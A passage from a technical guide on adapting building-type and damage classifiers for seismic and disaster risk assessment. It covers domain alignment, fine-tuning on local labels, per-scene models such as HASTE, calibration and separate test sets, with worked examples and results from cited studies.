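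The Valparaíso study also drew its building mixes from Dirichlet distributions, but Gómez Zapata and colleagues set the spread of the mixes by hand instead of basing it on the 604 buildings inspected. Even at their highest level of trust, the mixes varied about as much as a survey of 50 buildings would imply, which is more than three times the spread that sampling error in the actual survey would justify. The extra spread is sensible for a survey in which the engineers had misjudged ductility in most cases, because a distribution based only on the number of buildings assumes that every label is right.

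## Adapting or retraining the classifier

Correcting the totals leaves every individual label unchanged. In the running example, the analyst now knows that the city has about 4,000 masonry buildings, but the classifier still labels 1,600 of them as concrete. If the city offers strengthening grants only to owners of buildings labelled masonry, the owners of those 1,600 buildings get nothing. To reach them, the city has to inspect far more buildings or change the classifier. The methods for changing it differ mainly in how much local data they need.

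### When a corrected total is enough

A user who needs only the loss for a whole city or a few large districts may gain little from retraining. Suppose engineers have inspected 400 random buildings, and the original classifier gets 19% of labels wrong. If the analyst uses all 400 buildings to correct the original classifier, the mean loss ratio has a standard error of 0.0042. If the analyst instead retrains the classifier on 200 of them and cuts its error rate to 12%, only 200 remain for the correction, and the standard error rises to 0.0049. Retraining would have to cut the error rate to about 9% to match the original standard error.

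(There is a way to use all 400 twice. The analyst trains one classifier on each half, corrects it with the other half and averages the two results. At an error rate of 12%, the standard error would then be about 0.0035.)

The classifier has to change when people act on its labels for individual buildings, for example to choose which houses to strengthen, or when they need to find buildings of a class it doesn't include. A correction to the city's total can add the cost of damaged rammed-earth houses, but it can't show where those houses are.

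### Aligning two populations without labels

The least demanding kind of domain adaptation uses unlabelled cases from the target population. Its adversarial form uses a network with three parts. An extractor turns each case into a list of features, a classifier predicts the class from those features, and a discriminator uses the same features to predict which population the case came from.

Zhang and Liang (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework*, describe the training steps:

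1. The extractor computes features for a batch of cases from both populations.
2. The classifier learns from the labelled training cases, and the discriminator learns from all the cases.
3. The extractor changes so that the classifier does better and the discriminator does worse.

For the third step, the software multiplies the discriminator's correction signal by −λ before passing it to the extractor. The extractor therefore minimises

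classification loss − λ × discriminator loss

If this works, the discriminator does no better than chance, and the classifier can use the same rule in both places. The choice of λ is a compromise because, as Xu and Noh (2020) warn in *PhyMDAN*, forcing the features of different buildings to look alike can easily remove the information that indicates damage.

The method assumes that both populations have the same classes in similar proportions, and that cases with matching features belong to the same class. Training does not check the last assumption, because the discriminator never receives target labels. If plastered masonry in the target city looks like plastered concrete in the training city, the features already match and the error remains. According to lecture slides by Furnari, standard domain adaptation cannot solve true concept shift, where the same features indicate different classes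 in the two populations, as in the plaster example.

### How alignment can match the wrong classes

Suppose the training city is 70% concrete and 30% masonry, and the target city is 30% concrete and 70% masonry. Before adaptation, the classifier makes no errors in the training city and correctly labels 90% of each type in the target city. It labels 66% of the target buildings as masonry, so with loss ratios of 0.30 for masonry and 0.10 for concrete, its loss estimate is only 3% too low.

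The analyst now aligns the features perfectly. The classifier must then assign each label to the same share of buildings in both cities, so it labels 30% of the target buildings masonry. Since 70% of them are masonry, at least 40% of the target labels are wrong. The mean loss ratio comes out at 0.16 instead of 0.24, a third too low, even though the classifier was good before alignment.

In a worse case, the extractor could give the target city's masonry the features of concrete, and its concrete the features of masonry. Each city would then have one group with 70% of its buildings and another with 30%, in the same places in feature space. The discriminator could not tell the cities apart, and the classifier would mislabel every building in the target city.

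*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* proved in 2019 that some error of this kind is unavoidable for any method that makes the features of the two populations alike while their class mixes differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a simple case. With perfect alignment and no errors in the training population, the target error exceeds half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two class mixes, which ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no class in common. In the example the divergence is 0.12, so the error must exceed 6%. Counting the labels gives a minimum of 40%, so a low bound does not show that the error is low.

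Adaptation can start to reduce accuracy partway through training. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes experiments on images of digits in which accuracy on the target images rose quickly and then fell, while accuracy on the training population kept rising. The fall was clearer when the proportions of each class differed more between the two populations. An analyst without target labels could not measure this fall and so would not know when to stop training.

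A thesis by Poole on monitoring the condition of structures suggests a way to avoid the problem. Sensors on a structure often record only its undamaged state, so Poole's methods align the populations using only undamaged target data, and the share of damaged cases can't distort the match. For building types, an analyst could try aligning the two cities using only buildings that permits show to be concrete, although this needs some local records.

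### Alignment on earthquake records

Zhang and Liang tested adversarial alignment on simulated three-storey and five-storey concrete frames, applying 5,400 scaled earthquake records to each. The network used the accelerations of a storey's floor and ceiling to predict which of three grades described how far the storey had bent sideways. It learned from labelled records of the three-storey frame and unlabelled records from the first storey of the five-storey frame. Zhang and Liang gave more weight to storeys at a similar relative height.

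Without adaptation, the network was 90% accurate on the frame it was trained on, but its results on the taller frame were almost useless. Adaptation lowered accuracy on the original frame to 81% but raised it to 72% on the taller one. That gain is real, because always choosing the most common grade would have been right only 40% of the time.

The class mixes were unusually favourable, though, because they were nearly the same for both frames. The three grades made up 39%, 41% and 20% of the records for one frame and 38%, 40% and 22% for the other. They were this similar because the two frames had similar designs and were subjected to the same earthquakes. The class mix in a new city may not match as closely.

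A follow-up paper, *Bayesian-Optimized Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Post-Earthquake Damage Assessment* (Zhang and Liang, 2026), replaces the height-based weights with an automatic search for the weights that give the highest accuracy on the target building. Measuring accuracy requires labels, which the method is supposed to do without, and the paper doesn't explain how this was resolved. If the search used the target's true grades, the result does not show what a user without labels would get. The paper reports that accuracy still fell on the taller frame, but the model ranked the severity of damage consistently.

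Xu and Noh moved a model from simulated buildings to experimental data from a real four-storey building. At best, it detected damage with 100% accuracy and chose the correct damage grade out of five 70% of the time. All these models use vibration sensors, so their results show that alignment can help with structural damage but give little evidence about façades.

### When the class lists differ

Ordinary alignment forces an unseen class into one of the known ones. If a tenth of the target city's houses have rammed-earth walls, the extractor has to give them features that match masonry, concrete or wood, because those are the only classes in the training city.

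The Institute of Signal Processing and System Theory (2024) in Stuttgart defines universal domain adaptation as adapting a classifier when the inputs differ between the training and target populations and some classes exist in only one of them. A typical method scores each target case for how likely it is to belong to a shared class, using signs such as the classifier's confidence and the case's resemblance to the training population. It then aligns the high-scoring cases with the training data and labels the rest "unknown".

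This method assumes that unseen classes get low scores, a weakness it shares with out-of-distribution detection. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 buildings are rammed earth and the method marks 400 of them as unknown. It treats the other 600 as belonging to classes in the training data and trains the extractor to make them look more like masonry, which could make the classifier more confident in the wrong label. The cut-off for "unknown" is also hard to choose without labels. A risk model has no vulnerability function for "unknown", so an engineer still has to find out what the flagged buildings are.

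*Transfer of automated building characterization model for seismic risk assessment* (Dautriche, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of South Brittany, applies universal domain adaptation to building classifiers for earthquake risk. Of the work discussed here, it most closely matches the problem of an incomplete building list. The most important figures for a user in any such test are the share of unseen buildings that the method marks as unknown, the share of ordinary buildings it wrongly marks as unknown, and the accuracy for each class before and after adaptation.

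### Fine-tuning on local labels

In fine-tuning, the analyst continues training the existing network on labelled cases from the target population. Unlike alignment, this can correct meaning shift, because the labels show what plaster means locally.

Adapting or retraining the classifier cannot add information that the photographs lack. In the earlier plaster example, 800 of every 1,000 buildings in the target city are concrete and 200 are masonry. Plaster covers 80 of the concrete buildings and 100 of the masonry ones. If plaster is the only clue, the original classifier labels every building concrete and is right 80% of the time. A perfectly retrained classifier would label plastered buildings as masonry and be right 82% of the time. It would find half of the masonry buildings, where the original found none, but 80 of its 180 masonry labels would be wrong.

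In *Robust Building Damage Detection in Cross-Disaster Settings Using Domain Adaptation*, Mouradi and Kshirsagar (2026) took the 12 networks that won an earlier competition on the xBD disaster images and fine-tuned them on Ida-BD, a set of 87 pairs of satellite images from before and after Hurricane Ida struck Louisiana in 2021. They used 80% of the pairs for fine-tuning, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. The paper also lists Ida-BD results from an earlier study by Parupati and colleagues, which included CORAL, a simple form of label-free alignment. The table gives the F1 score for each grade of damage, where 1 is perfect.

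| Model | Intact | Minor | Major | Destroyed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study, unadapted | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Earlier study, label-free alignment | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Earlier study, fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 2026 study, unadapted | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 2026 study, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

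Fine-tuning helped in both studies, while alignment barely helped. The gain from fine-tuning was 0.04 in one study and 0.35 in the other, so its size depends heavily on the rest of the method. The scores for destroyed buildings are also unstable, ranging from 0.00 to 0.52 when Mouradi and Kshirsagar sharpened the images or changed their contrast before fine-tuning. The test set had only about nine image pairs, so the best average in the paper, 0.56, is probably partly due to luck.

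How few labels are enough? Gapp, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fine-Tuning For Building Damage Assessment with High-Resolution Optical Satellite Imagery*, studied this with 5,075 labelled buildings in six Ukrainian cities damaged in the war. To avoid overfitting, they used low-rank adaptation, which keeps each trained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + s · W↓W↑

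Here s is a constant, and W↓ and W↑ are two thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and outputs, W₀ has a million numbers. If the thin matrices are four numbers wide, as in the tests with few labels, training adjusts 8,000 numbers.

The table shows how well the model graded damage in the half of each city held out from training. Twelve buildings per grade take about half an hour to label.

| City | Unadapted | 12 buildings per grade | All labels from the other half |
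|---|---|---|---|
| Mariupol | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Bakhmut | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Sievierodonetsk | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Rubizhne | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The score overstates the gain for Mariupol. It is the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for the four grades, so one very low value pulls it down. Most of the rise came from major damage, where F1 went from 0.04 to 0.37. The ordinary average rose from 0.36 to 0.51, which is still a good improvement for half an hour.

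Gapp and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on five cities and tested it on the sixth. The overall score improved in every city. It rose from 0.17 to 0.57 in Sievierodonetsk, but only from 0.18 to 0.24 in Hostomel-Irpin, where a cluster of small metal-roofed industrial buildings looked unlike anything in the other cities. Labels from a similar city can therefore be a useful substitute for local ones. However, scores for some damage grades fell. In Rubizhne, the F1 score for destroyed buildings dropped from 0.76 to 0.43, a serious loss if the user mainly wants to find destroyed buildings.

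Labelling equal numbers from each class can also introduce bias, because the classifier may learn that the classes are equally common. For the façade that is five times as likely on concrete buildings as on masonry ones, a classifier fine-tuned on equal numbers of each would give an 83% probability of concrete. The correct figure in the district with 10% concrete is 36%. The analyst can correct for this by estimating the local class mix from a random sample and weighting the labels to match.

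Some labels can be generated automatically. In *Rapid domain adaptation for disaster impact assessment*, Hertel, Geiß and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on images of the 2021 floods in Germany. The best method closed 86% of the gap between the unadapted model and one trained with full supervision. Combining adaptation with automatic labels based on the intensity of the hazard produced the largest gains, while a few human labels per class worked best for immediate action. These automatic labels are riskier where damage depends strongly on construction, since a weak house and a strong one would get the same label if exposed to the same hazard.

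### A new model for every scene

An analyst can also train a small new classifier on local labels alone instead of transferring the old one. HASTE, a web platform from Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab, does this for satellite images taken after disasters. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods.

In the first, the analyst outlines some intact buildings, damaged buildings and background on the new image. HASTE trains a network on those outlines, classifies every pixel in the scene and calculates what fraction of each building's footprint is damaged. One round takes an hour or two.

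The second method uses general features from a large vision model trained on other images. HASTE averages these features inside each building footprint, the analyst labels a few buildings, and a logistic regression scores the rest within seconds. The analyst can immediately see how each new label changes the map and add more where it looks wrong.

Neither method carries over the old classifier's rules or class mix, and adding a missing class only requires examples of it. Both depend on labels that cover the variety in the scene and features that can separate the classes. A rare type with only two labelled examples will probably still cause errors.

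The researchers tested the second method on xBD, using parts of each disaster that the classifier was not trained on. With 1% of the labels, or a few dozen buildings per disaster, the best version had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for a standard network fine-tuned on the same share. With 10% of the labels, the small classifier reached 0.91, higher than the standard network's 0.88 with all of them. Part of its advantage may come from having a separate classifier for each disaster, since the standard network had to serve them all. The test didn't include an unadapted model, so it doesn't show how much HASTE improves on reusing an old model.

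Results from Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025, show why a local model still needs to be checked locally. Recall is the share of damaged buildings that were flagged on the map, and precision is the share of flagged buildings that were actually damaged. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of flagged buildings to damaged ones.

| Area | Recall | Precision | Implied count of damaged buildings |
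|---|---|---|---|
| Black River | 96% | 82% | 17% too high |
| Montego Bay | 86% | 71% | 21% too high |
| St. Elizabeth | 76% | 91% | 16% too low |

The bias changed direction between areas hit by the same hurricane. HASTE therefore estimates the total from a separate validation sample and reports a 95% interval. For Black River, the interval was 26,000 to 37,000 damaged buildings.

The people who label these samples usually work from the same images as the classifier, so they can miss the same damage. Robinson and colleagues cite an independent ground-truth check of their damage map for the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. The map showed only 43% of the damaged health facilities, partly because it excluded rubble outside a building's outline.

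*Few-Shot Housing Element Detection with Vision Transformers* (Slik, Gueulet and Lathourakis, 2026) applies a similar design to street photographs. It combines a pretrained vision model with a random forest, using 21 labelled images for each of seven building elements, and detects the elements with a mean accuracy above 95%. This is encouraging for the visible parts of a façade, but the material behind the plaster is harder to identify.

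### Confidence after adaptation

Zhang and Liang, Mouradi and Kshirsagar, Gapp and colleagues, and Robinson and colleagues measured their models' accuracy or how well the models ranked cases. None measured calibration after adaptation, so there is no reason to trust an adapted model's confidence more than the original's until someone checks its calibration.

A network fine-tuned on 48 buildings can fit all of them perfectly, which encourages overconfidence. Alignment trains the network to make target cases look like training cases, so a distance score based on the aligned features may no longer flag unfamiliar buildings. The analyst also has to refit any temperature or abstention threshold on local labels, because values set before the adaptation are out of date.

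### Why the test buildings must be new

The analyst's earlier local confusion matrix describes the old classifier. The adapted classifier makes different errors, so correcting its totals requires a new matrix or a new average error, measured on buildings that weren't used for fine-tuning. The classifier has already learned the labels of the fine-tuning buildings and will look too accurate on them.

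Buildings used to choose between versions of the classifier are also unsuitable for measuring its accuracy. Suppose an analyst tests ten versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 50 buildings. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 88% by luck alone. Using the buildings' labels to decide when to stop training causes the same problem.

The analyst should therefore divide the local labels into separate sets for training, choosing a model and testing. *BRIGHT* (2025) uses a minimal version of this split for new disasters, with one labelled image pair for training, one for validation and most of the remaining pairs for testing. The test buildings should be a random sample of the city, even if the analyst picked the training buildings to cover rare types. It is safest to draw the test sample first and withhold its labels from whoever trains the model.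 The analyst should also run the original classifier on the test sample, because fine-tuning can worsen performance on one class while the average improves.
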